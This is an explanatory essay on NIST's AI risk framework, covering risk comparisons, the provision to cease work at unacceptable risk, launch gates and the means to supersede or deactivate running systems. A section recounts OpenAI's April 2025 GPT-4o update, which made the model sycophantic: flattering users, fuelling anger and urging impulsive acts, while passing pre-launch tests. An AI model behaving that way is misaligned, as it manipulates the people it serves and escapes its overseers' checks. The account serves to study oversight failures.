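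Their dispute with Kleinberg and colleagues over joint replacements shows how hard the counting can be. Some patients die within a year of a hip or knee operation, too soon to benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that redirecting surgery away from the riskiest 10 percent of Medicare patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation averted, nearly four patients would lose their place because of a wrong prediction. But the operations would go to other eligible patients, who are now waiting. Whether the policy does good depends on how much each group would gain from surgery, which a prediction of death does not measure.

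Driving is a better case for the objection, because crashes are easier to count and human drivers kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers, using data on trips through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 99 percent). They had 96 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles at intersections that caused any reported injury (87 to 99 percent).

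The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a large reduction. Waymo's researchers did the study, so independent replication would be useful. The study also covers too few miles to settle the effect on deaths, since US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. Still, a city that kept these cars off the road given these results would need to explain why it accepted a higher rate of injuries.

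The comparison with human drivers does not show that driverless taxis are the best way to reduce crashes, because a city could also lower speed limits or run more buses. Similarly, in criminal justice, the usual comparison is between a judge and an algorithm that predicts who will miss a court date. According to Wang and colleagues, reminding defendants of their court dates is enough to reduce the number they miss. Reminders work without any prediction, so a study that compares only judges and algorithms would leave them out.

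### What a fair comparison includes

A fair comparison measures every option against the same goal. The university's goal is to keep students enrolled, and identifying likely dropouts is only one step towards it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. If the university compares options only on predictive accuracy, it will leave out grants and extra advisers, because they make no predictions to score.

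The options also need to be tested on the same population. Dressel and Farid, for example, tested the formula and COMPAS on the same defendants. For Waymo, the relevant human drivers are those on similar streets in the same cities, because a national average would include rural highways where its taxis did not operate. The university should also check results separately for groups such as part-time students, whose attendance may look irregular for harmless reasons.

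Costs should include software, monitoring, appeals and staff time spent on false alarms. Suppose the university's advisers can see 200 students a year. The model picks 200 students of whom 90 would otherwise drop out, and the simple rule picks 200 of whom 80 would. If advising keeps one in five of those would-be dropouts enrolled, the university retains 18 students using the model and 16 using the rule. The model costs $60,000 a year more to run. That money could instead pay for another adviser to see the next 100 students on the rule's list. If 25 of them would otherwise drop out, advising retains 5 more, for a total of 21. The more accurate model is therefore the worse choice here, though it could be the better one if it also identified which students would respond to help.

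Finally, the university should consider how easily it could reverse its decision. If it declines to build the model this year, it can usually build it next year, but students who leave in the meantime may not come back. Buying the model and dismissing its experienced advisers may leave the university unable to return to the old method if the model performs poorly. A trial in one department, with the advisers still in their jobs, would limit both losses and provide the local figures needed for the comparison.

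## When negative risk is unacceptable and work should cease

The university could choose freely between its options because none was likely to cause severe harm. The choice is narrower for more dangerous systems because, under section 1.2.3, work should cease while negative risk is unacceptable. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk in this cessation provision.

### What the provision covers

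The examples call for different kinds of evidence. Suppose a town's water company uses AI software to set the dose of treatment chemicals.

- **Significant negative impacts are imminent.** The dose has been creeping up and will pass the safe limit tomorrow. Nobody is ill yet, so the engineers are relying on a forecast.
- **Severe harms are actually occurring.** Residents are in the hospital, and tests of the water show why.
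- **Catastrophic risks are present.** An intruder could use the software to poison the whole town. Nobody has tried, so the company has only an estimate of how likely this is.

NIST introduces the examples with "such as", so other risks can be unacceptable too. The company might decide that a very slight daily overdose is unacceptable if it continues for years.

The provision applies to development as well as deployment because building and testing a system can be dangerous. If the water company tests unfinished software on the real pumps, postponing the launch does not protect anyone from those tests. But a ban on all development would also stop the engineers from fixing the fault, and the risk might then never become manageable. NIST does not spell out an exception for repairs, but the sensible reading is that only the work that creates the risk should cease, and engineers can keep diagnosing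 and repairing the software on a copy with no connection to the pumps.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, points out that the word "should" makes the provision a recommendation, which companies are free to ignore.

Work has to stop safely. If the water company switches off the software when nobody is on duty to set the dose by hand, the town may get untreated water. Work may resume once the company can manage the risk, but NIST sets no time limit, so the suspension could last indefinitely.

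### A ceiling compared with a weighing of costs and benefits

Suppose a system yields $10 million a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. Its expected net value is positive:

$10 million − (0.001 × $5 billion) = $10 million − $5 million = $5 million a year

An organization that only weighs expected costs and benefits would proceed. A ceiling would first rule out every option above a certain level of risk, and the organization would then weigh the options that remain. If the ceiling for a loss of this size were 1 in 10,000 a year, the system's risk would be ten times the limit, even if the yield doubled to $20 million. The cessation provision is closer to a ceiling because it doesn't mention benefits.

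One justification for giving up an expected $5 million a year is that estimates of rare events are unreliable. The system breaks even at a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a loss, so the calculation gives the wrong answer if the true chance is more than twice the estimate. Experience with the system would not reveal the error quickly, because the probability of running for ten years without a loss is 99 percent at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and 98 percent at 1 in 500.

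A ceiling also protects people who would bear the loss without sharing in the profit. If the company that owns the system has only $1 billion in assets, it can't pay for more than $1 billion of the damage. Its expected loss is then $1 million a year, and its expected net gain is $9 million. Other people bear the remaining $4 million of expected loss. If the system yielded only $3 million a year, the company would still expect to gain $2 million, while society would expect to lose $2 million.

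Some losses are also too large to average out over time. If 100 companies each ran a system like this and the risks were independent, there would be about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one $5 billion loss in any year. A wealthy country could absorb that loss and still come out ahead, but not one that destroyed the institutions or killed the people who were supposed to enjoy the later gains.

A ceiling on risk can rule out a system that makes people safer. Suppose manual control of the water plant has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a mass poisoning and the software has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The software exceeds a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, but switching it off would make a poisoning five times as likely. Under the framework, work should cease "in a safe manner", and returning to a more dangerous method is hardly safe. The company could keep the software running while it prepares a better replacement,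 but that would not justify extending the software to other towns in the meantime.

Read literally, the provision might also require a fleet of driverless taxis to stop after one fatal crash, even if human drivers would have killed more people. But section 1.2.3 begins by warning that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, since organizations cannot prevent every incident. The provision also refers to risk "levels", so one crash matters mainly as evidence of the crash rate or of a fault that could cause more crashes. The hospital whose model suppresses warnings for children, by contrast, already knows about the fault and can go back to its fixed list at once.

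### How the wording changed during 2022

The first draft of NIST's framework, released on March 17, 2022, had an outcome under Map that required a system's benefits to outweigh its risks. Ideally, an independent third party or experts who had not been front-line developers of the system would make this judgment. BSA, a software industry association, quoted the passage when it compared the draft with its own framework. In version 1.0, people who did not build a system still help to assess it, but the organization decides whether to proceed.

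The second draft, of August 18, 2022, contains an earlier version of the cessation provision. NIST changed it in several ways before publishing the final text:

| Second draft | Version 1.0 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | The recommendation applies whenever the condition is met. |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | The test no longer depends on how a system ranks against others. |
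| "where", before the examples | "such as where" | The examples become illustrations, and other cases can qualify. |
| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Minor impacts no longer count. |
| "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" | Responses other than reducing the risk may be enough to restart work. |

The change from "highest" to "unacceptable" is an improvement. Every organization has a highest-risk system, so the earlier wording could have applied to a system that poses little risk, such as a spam filter. An organization with several dangerous systems might also have stopped only the worst of them.

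The change from "mitigated" to "managed" weakens the condition for restarting. Under MANAGE 1.3, an organization can respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it. The water company could buy insurance and claim to be managing the risk of a mass poisoning, even though the water would be as dangerous as before. An organization that takes the provision seriously should restart only when it has reduced the likelihood or severity of the harm.

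NIST also moved the provision from a section on risk tolerance to one on risk prioritization. Avanade, a technology consultancy, had objected in a comment on NIST's draft that priorities come from measuring risk, not from risk tolerance. The move fits that comment, though NIST may have had other reasons.

Five researchers gave the provision its clearest support in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), where they quoted the sentence and asked NIST to keep it. They argued that people broadly agree it is important to prioritize such risks, and that NIST already had a precedent for considering catastrophes. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers to a catalog of security controls, which in turn refers to SP 800-30, a guide to assessing risks to information systems. The guide's scale for rating harm includes criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

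Four of the five had already written guidance on catastrophic risk that NIST could adopt, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write it in depth. The February 2023 revision, released just after version 1.0 of the framework, observed that NIST had treated catastrophic risks mostly as a challenge for the framework and had given little detailed guidance on them.

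Companies that commented on the second draft focused on passages other than the cessation provision. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, proposed no change to the provision but wanted a new paragraph in the same section about low-risk systems, for which some measurements might not be worth their cost. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, came closer to challenging the provision. It asked NIST to clarify that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk "high or infinite", and argued that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology.

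NIST seems to have accepted part of this. Section 1.2.1 of the final text includes the point about unmeasurable risks and a remark on the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods", a phrase that also appears in ITI's letter. But NIST left out the argument about halting and extended the point about unmeasurable risks to cover low risk as well as high.

### Objections to the provision

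Under section 1.2.2, each organization decides how much risk to tolerate, so a company could avoid ever having to stop work by raising its tolerance. Avanade even suggested that organizations revisit their tolerance to align it more closely with their strategy and market position.

The provision's examples limit how far a company can rely on its own risk tolerance to justify continuing. NIST presents them as cases of unacceptable risk without making them depend on the organization's tolerance. If the water company's software has poisoned residents and put them in the hospital, the company cannot cite a high risk tolerance to claim that it is following the provision. The examples are most useful when harm is visible. A company can still dispute whether an expected impact is "significant", and it can still apply its own tolerance to cases that resemble none of the examples.

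The phrase "catastrophic risks are present" is harder to defend. Almost any powerful system has some chance, however small, of contributing to a disaster, so the phrase could apply to nearly all of them. A developer could also argue that it applies to none, because nobody has shown that any particular system is likely to cause a disaster.

The scale in SP 800-30, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce with small changes, does not solve this problem. Its examples of a "severe or catastrophic" effect include major financial loss to an organization and harm to individuals that involves loss of life. By that standard, a driverless taxi presents a catastrophic risk because it could kill a passenger. The cessation provision can hardly apply to every such case, because elsewhere in the AI RMF, NIST says that a potential for serious injury or death calls for the most urgent prioritization and the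 most thorough risk management. That guidance would make little sense if work always had to stop.

Barrett and colleagues add factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. These include:

- failures that occur together across critical infrastructure or essential services
- small harms that accumulate or reinforce each other across a society
- bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way
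- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the one the developer intended
- the ability to speed up improvements in the most advanced AI systems
- goals that leave out something important, such as a short-term metric that stands in for a long-term outcome

These factors are more relevant to AI, but using them as a rule for ceasing work would stop too many projects. Barrett and colleagues count BERT, a Google language model from 2018, among the general-purpose systems with substantial potential to affect society. BERT is tiny by current standards, and few people would now say that Google should have halted work on it. The factors are better used as Barrett and colleagues suggest, to identify systems that need an in-depth assessment.

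The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a UC Berkeley guide to applying the AI RMF to general-purpose models, offers a narrower test. It recommends policies to prevent "risks with substantial probability of inadequately mitigated catastrophic outcomes". This would exclude a remote chance of disaster, or a serious danger that the developer had adequately mitigated. The test fits NIST's definition of risk, which includes both likelihood and severity. Developers would still have to decide what probability is "substantial".

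The provision also leaves a gap for risks that cannot be measured, because it does not settle who has to produce the evidence. A developer that cannot tell whether a risk is high or low can argue that the provision does not apply because nobody has shown the risk to be unacceptable, but the developer has not shown the risk to be acceptable either.

Statistics can narrow the uncertainty for some risks. If a system completes *n* independent, realistic trials without a failure, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses lead to a particular failure therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. This method is useful for software that sets chemical doses, because engineers can run thousands of simulations, though the result is only as reliable as the simulator. It is much less useful for assessing the risk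 of deliberate attacks, because attackers look for conditions the tests left out.

Barrett and colleagues advise organizations not to ignore scenarios whose probability or consequences they cannot yet measure, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. An organization can record and track such a scenario in its risk register, a running list of known risks, but that doesn't determine whether work may continue. A reasonable rule would depend on the possible harm. A developer could go ahead despite an unmeasured risk of minor, reversible errors, but would first need evidence of safety if the unmeasured risk were of mass casualties.

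Finally, the company that profits from a system also judges whether its risk is acceptable. In the example above, the company with $1 billion in assets expects to gain $9 million a year from a system that is worth only $5 million to society. Even honest managers could set the limit too high, because most of the possible loss does not appear in the company's accounts. People who might be harmed have less influence. NIST's second draft gave them a "consultative role", and in version 1.0 they inform the decision-makers.

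Because the framework is voluntary, it cannot require that someone outside the organization decide whether a risk is acceptable, but an organization can make its own decision easier to check. In comments on the first draft, BSA recommended that executives make the go/no-go decision for high-risk systems and that the documentation explain why the organization considered the remaining risks acceptable. An auditor, a court or a new chief executive can use those written reasons to see what the company knew when it decided to continue.

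Insurers or courts may also make the provision harder to ignore. Barrett and colleagues predicted that they might expect developers of high-stakes systems to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. A company that continued despite severe harm might then have to explain why it departed from the AI RMF. This pressure helps most after someone has already suffered harm, and NIST concedes that using the AI RMF alone will not provide the right incentives for managing risk.

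### Attempts to set thresholds

NIST later adapted the framework to AI that produces text, images and other content in the Generative AI Profile. It describes a profile as an application of the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology, based partly on the user's own risk tolerance. The Generative AI Profile also appears to suggest that organizations prepare a plan for halting development or deployment of a generative system that poses unacceptable risk. The plan would establish who stops the work and how, but the organization would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

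*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* goes further by asking developers to set policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds. It interprets the cessation provision as a strong suggestion that organizations should consider catastrophic risks unacceptable, which is a fair reading of NIST's third example. A developer's thresholds should therefore be strict enough to cover catastrophes, even if the developer would tolerate other large losses.

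A useful threshold has to be specific enough for someone to tell when the organization has crossed it. The water company could decide to disconnect its software from the pumps if any of the following is true:

1. The engineers estimate that the software has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a death.
2. The engineers lack the evidence to show that the chance is below that figure.
3. The chemical dose exceeds the legal limit for more than ten minutes.

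The company would reconnect the software only after its engineers had found and fixed the cause and an engineer from outside the project had checked the evidence.

Under the rule about missing evidence, the company decides in advance what it will do about a risk it cannot measure. An operator on the night shift can apply the dose limit without waiting for an analysis, because the limit doesn't depend on estimating a probability. An outside engineer checks the evidence, so the team that wants to resume using the software does not decide alone.

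The threshold also needs to specify a period, because small yearly risks add up. A 1-in-1,000 chance per year becomes about 2 percent over 20 years. Barrett and colleagues include this buildup among the systemic risks to society, and suggest that organizations ask whether their assessment would change if they looked beyond the next year. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard not working as expected or much more powerful AI systems arriving earlier than planned. The water company might have accepted the risk of an intruder when an attack required rare expertise, but it should reconsider if an AI model can now supply that expertise.

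The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Engineers could not derive the right figure from test results, because it depends on what the software does for the town, how safe the alternatives are, and what risk the residents are willing to bear. Unlike the company, a developer of a general-purpose model has no defined task or known population, so the probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Frontier developers therefore usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

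## Go/no-go gates and launch reviews

A threshold protects people only if someone checks it before the work goes ahead. A gate makes that check compulsory, because work cannot continue past it without a recorded decision by someone with the authority to refuse.

Suppose the water company wants to extend its dosing software to a second town. The company has a gate if the software stays disconnected from the second town's pumps until the chief engineer signs the approval, and she is free to refuse. If she signs a week after the software goes live, her signature only records a decision someone else has already made. If another engineer warns that the software isn't ready, that is advice, and the project manager may ignore it. If an operator watches the dose after the launch, that is monitoring, which can shorten an accident but cannot prevent the launch.

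### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has seven parts, which the water company might fill in like this:

| Part | The water company's gate |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulations using the second town's water, and a month in which the software suggests doses while operators set them by hand |
| Threshold | No overdose in 3,000 simulated days |
| Decision-maker | The chief engineer |
| Independence | An engineer from outside the project runs the tests, and the chief engineer's bonus does not depend on the launch date. |
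| Executive responsibility | The chief executive answers to the board for the decision. |
| Conditions | An operator stays on duty around the clock for the first three months. |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after a year, or sooner if the vendor changes the software. |

The company should write down the threshold before it sees the results, as it should with its risk tolerance. The Generative AI Profile suggests that organizations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them when deciding whether to approve deployment, though MANAGE 1.1 doesn't mention thresholds.

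The AI RMF calls for only limited independence from the development team. Under MEASURE 1.3, people who did not serve as front-line developers help to assess the system, but they can report to the same manager as the developers. MEASURE 1.3 also applies only to assessment, so the head of the development team could approve a launch despite an unfavorable assessment. BSA had asked NIST to add independent layers of review and clear escalation paths to the accountability provisions in Govern, but the final version of those provisions includes neither.

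GOVERN 2.3 became slightly firmer during drafting. In the second draft, executives "consider" decisions about risk to be their responsibility, while in the final text they take responsibility for them. They can still delegate the decisions. Making executives responsible creates a difficulty because the people senior enough to refuse a launch have often promised it to customers or investors. One solution is to let an independent reviewer refuse the launch. Only an executive above both the reviewer and the development team could then overrule the refusal, and they would have to give their reasons in writing.

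NIST also changed its description of the decision that follows *Map*. The second draft's section on *Map* referred to "a go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system, "based on an assessment of impacts". Version 1.0 calls it an "initial" decision and omits the phrase about impacts. The draft could be read as letting one approval cover everything from design to deployment. The word "initial" rules that out, though NIST doesn't say how many decisions should follow. An early approval should therefore cover only the next stage of work. For example, the water company could approve building a simulator for the second town without approving a connection to the pumps. A gate can also control a restart, as in the guidance from NIST and its partner agencies on confirming containment before AI agents resume work.

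### Gates in government, banks and AI companies

US federal agencies already use a formal gate for their information systems, whether or not those systems use AI. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) describes the process. It is separate from the AI RMF, despite the similar name, and deals with security and privacy. According to NIST's FAQ on the framework, a system needs a valid authorization to operate before it goes into operation and to continue operating.

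A senior official, called the authorizing official, makes the decision after reviewing a package of evidence that includes the assessors' findings and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. The official can deny authorization, according to Rise8, a software company that works with government. The security control, as reproduced by the reference site ATO Pathways, requires the official to decide before the system begins operating and to update the authorization periodically.

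This process has most of the parts of a complete gate, but its scope is narrow. An authorizing official could correctly find that Epic's first sepsis model kept patient data secure, even though the model missed two in three cases. An agency that treats the authorization as approval of the whole system would not check whether the system works.

Banks have a comparable process for the models they use to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get changes made.

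A bank generally validates a model before using it, but the guidance accepts that an "urgent business need" may require using it sooner. If a sudden recession makes the old model useless, for example, an unvalidated replacement may be better than nothing. A bank that uses a model before validation should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Almost any team with a deadline can describe its need as urgent, so the bank should require someone outside that team to approve the exception.

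The 2026 guidance is also weaker on the power to refuse than the 2011 version, which said that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. The new version says reviewers should have influence, but its section on roles and responsibilities gives nobody a specific power to refuse. The regulators say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. Each bank's own policy therefore determines whether validation is a gate.

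The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a separate framework that helps its examiners assess how banks use them but creates no new requirements. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that examiners can sort uses into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. The tiers depend on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does on its own. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

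The OCC's point that an approval can quickly go out of date applies to gates in any industry. Validating generative AI once may not be enough, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), because its outputs vary and its behavior can change when someone edits a prompt or a vendor updates the model. Giving an agent access to customer accounts can also change its risk, even if the model stays the same. A bank should therefore set its approval to expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the model, its instructions or its permissions change significantly.

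An approval means little if the reviewer can't realistically refuse. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that reviewers may need enough expertise, information and time, as well as the authority to reject or halt an action. Someone at a bank who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour shift, without a break, has 48 seconds for each. Most of those approvals would be a formality, even though the bank could describe this person as a gate on every payment.

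AI companies have set up their own reviews. At Microsoft, product teams must report "sensitive uses" of AI to the Office of Responsible AI. These are uses that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews evidence about severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on such risks, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

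| Process | Who can block | Who can overrule a refusal | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal authorization to operate | The authorizing official | Presumably the agency's head, who is legally responsible for its information security | Little, because the evidence describes security weaknesses; the government does list the cloud services it has authorized |
| Bank model validation | Whoever the bank's policy names | Whoever the bank's policy names, usually senior management | Almost nothing; examiners can see the records but keep them confidential |
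| Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | The Office of Responsible AI can set requirements; it is less clear whether it can refuse alone | Presumably senior executives | Summary figures and selected examples |
| OpenAI's review of severe risks | The chief executive or a delegate | The board of directors | Reports called system cards for major launches, which sometimes include the group's conclusions |

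In all four cases, the people who decide either work for the organization that wants to use or sell the system or sit on its board. Outsiders also rarely learn about refusals. If a review never blocks a launch, the published record usually isn't enough to tell whether the review is so strict that teams fix every problem beforehand or whether the reviewers approve everything they receive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

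OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of a failed launch review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

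The cause was in the model's training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

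Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. None of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages it.

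Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease, despite good results elsewhere. It chose to launch because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

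The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests included user ratings among their measures, and those ratings had also helped to train the update. A model that had learned to please users was likely to score well on them. Only the expert testers picked up the problem during the review, although their impressions were vague.

The update reached users and was gone again within a week:

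- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday, April 25:** It finished the release and started two days of monitoring.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

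A review in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded that OpenAI had released the update too early, citing the lack of tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's own account supports this criticism. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process included none of that work.

OpenAI announced several changes to that process:

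1. It would formally treat problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
2. It would add tests for sycophancy.
3. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.
4. It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
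5. It would improve its standard tests and A/B tests.
6. It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
7. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change is the most important, because testers' concerns could not formally block a launch under the old process. But OpenAI did not say who would weigh those concerns or how serious they would have to be. A manager with favorable data could still overrule a tester who finds a model "slightly off". The new tests for sycophancy are easier to enforce, though they only cover a fault that OpenAI already knows about.

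OpenAI's quick rollback to the old version limited the damage but could not undo it. For example, the rollback would not restore the job of someone who had quit on the model's encouragement.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI asked whether the testers' unease was enough to stop the launch. It could instead have asked whether it had enough evidence to go ahead, which would have required the team to show that the launch was safe rather than requiring a reviewer to show that it was dangerous. When the evidence is incomplete, this difference can change the decision.

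The AI RMF puts the burden of proof on the team, at least for deployment. Under MEASURE 2.5 and MEASURE 2.6, the system to be deployed "is demonstrated" to be valid, reliable and safe. This makes sense because the team knows the system best, controls the data and can run more tests, while a reviewer may have a few days and limited access. Requiring reviewers to prove danger also rewards teams for not testing, since a company that never tests for sycophancy has no failed test to explain.

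The *Challenger* disaster shows what can happen when people raising concerns have to prove that a launch is unsafe. On the evening before the space shuttle's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The company recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the presidential commission that the company normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night it felt it had to prove it wasn't ready, and couldn't.

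There are also good arguments against making the team prove safety in every case. No amount of testing can rule out every fault, so a reviewer who demands proof can block anything. Reviewers may get the blame for an accident they allowed but seldom for a useful system they delayed, so they have a reason to refuse too often. Delay can also prolong harm if an update fixes a fault in the current version. A team can't do much about a tester's complaint that a model feels slightly off unless the tester can give examples.

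A gate doesn't have to treat unease as either proof or noise. Suppose that 1 in 10 updates has a serious behavioral fault. An A/B test passes 95 percent of sound updates and 90 percent of faulty ones, because users like the fault. Expert testers are uneasy about 20 percent of sound updates and 60 percent of faulty ones. If an update passes the A/B test but makes the testers uneasy, and the two results are otherwise unrelated, the odds that it is faulty are:

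(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.32

The probability that the update is faulty is now about 24 percent, up from 10 percent. The testers' unease triples the odds, while the A/B result barely changes them. If a week's delay would cost $1 million and be enough to find the fault, the company should wait whenever releasing a faulty update would cost more than about $4.2 million. The company can justify a delay without proof of danger, but it shouldn't delay every update that a tester dislikes.

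As with unmeasured risks, the burden of proof should depend on the possible harm. A company can reasonably launch a new font in a chat window unless someone finds a problem, but it should need evidence before it changes how a model responds to people in distress. For changes between these extremes, a staged release can help, provided that each expansion has its own gate and the early users know they are testing something.

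Deadlines and past spending can distort the decision, whichever side has the burden of proof. The commission on the *Challenger* accident found that pressure to meet NASA's ambitious flight schedule had affected the shuttle program. In an experiment on sunk costs, or money already spent that can't be recovered, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an airline company. It could spend its remaining research money on a plane that radar could not detect, though a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 85 percent of participants chose to finish it, compared with 17 percent who chose to fund it when work had not yet started.

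The participants made hypothetical choices with no money at stake, so the effect in a real company could be larger or smaller. Still, the experiment suggests that gates are most useful early, before a team has spent most of its budget. Organizations do sometimes decide against a launch late in development, as OpenAI reportedly did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. To make a late refusal easier, an organization can ask the decision-maker whether they would launch the system if another company had built it and offered it for free. This question excludes the money already spent but keeps the evidence about the system's risks.

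## Superseding, disengaging, deactivating and restarting a running system

An AI system can go wrong even if approving it was the right decision. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organization should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and its staff should know who is responsible for doing so.

NIST does not define these verbs, except that the Playbook explains superseding as "bypassing". A triage model in an emergency department can illustrate the differences. The model scores how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and patients see a doctor in order of their scores.

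- **Supersede:** The model gives a man with chest pain a low priority, and a nurse moves him to the front. Everyone else's place still depends on the model.
- **Disengage:** After several such cases, the charge nurse disconnects the scores from the queue, and nurses set the priorities themselves. The model still runs in the background and stores its scores.
- **Deactivate:** The hospital's IT staff switch the model off, and it produces no scores at all.

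Disengaging the model protects these patients as well as deactivating it would. It also lets the hospital keep comparing the model's scores with the nurses' decisions, which will help when someone proposes using the model again. But an AI agent that can order tests or send messages can do harm for as long as it runs, so staff should switch it off unless they are sure they have removed all of its permissions.

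Staff can also apply these steps to a single component. If the triage model makes mistakes with children, the hospital could remove their scores from the queue and keep the rest, provided it has checked that the fault doesn't affect adults. The Playbook's phrase "deactivating/decommissioning" doesn't distinguish temporary stops from permanent ones, but a hospital can switch a model off overnight without committing to retire it.

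Each step may need to be taken by a different person. A nurse has to be able to overrule a score without asking anyone. Somebody on every shift should have the authority to disengage the model, so that staff can respond to a fault at 3 a.m. without waiting for a manager. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital can disengage it but only the vendor can deactivate it, so the contract should say how quickly the vendor must respond.

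### What "inconsistent with intended use" covers

The wording of MANAGE 2.4 appears to come from two federal documents of 2020. In February, the Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for federal uses of AI outside defense and national security. The order added "supersede" and changed the condition from unintended behavior to performance or outcomes inconsistent with a system's intended use "or this order". MANAGE 2.4 follows the executive order closely but omits "or this order".

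Those words gave agencies another reason to stop a system, whereas MANAGE 2.4 mentions only intended use. The order's principles include lawfulness and safety, so a system could work as an agency intended and still be inconsistent with the order.

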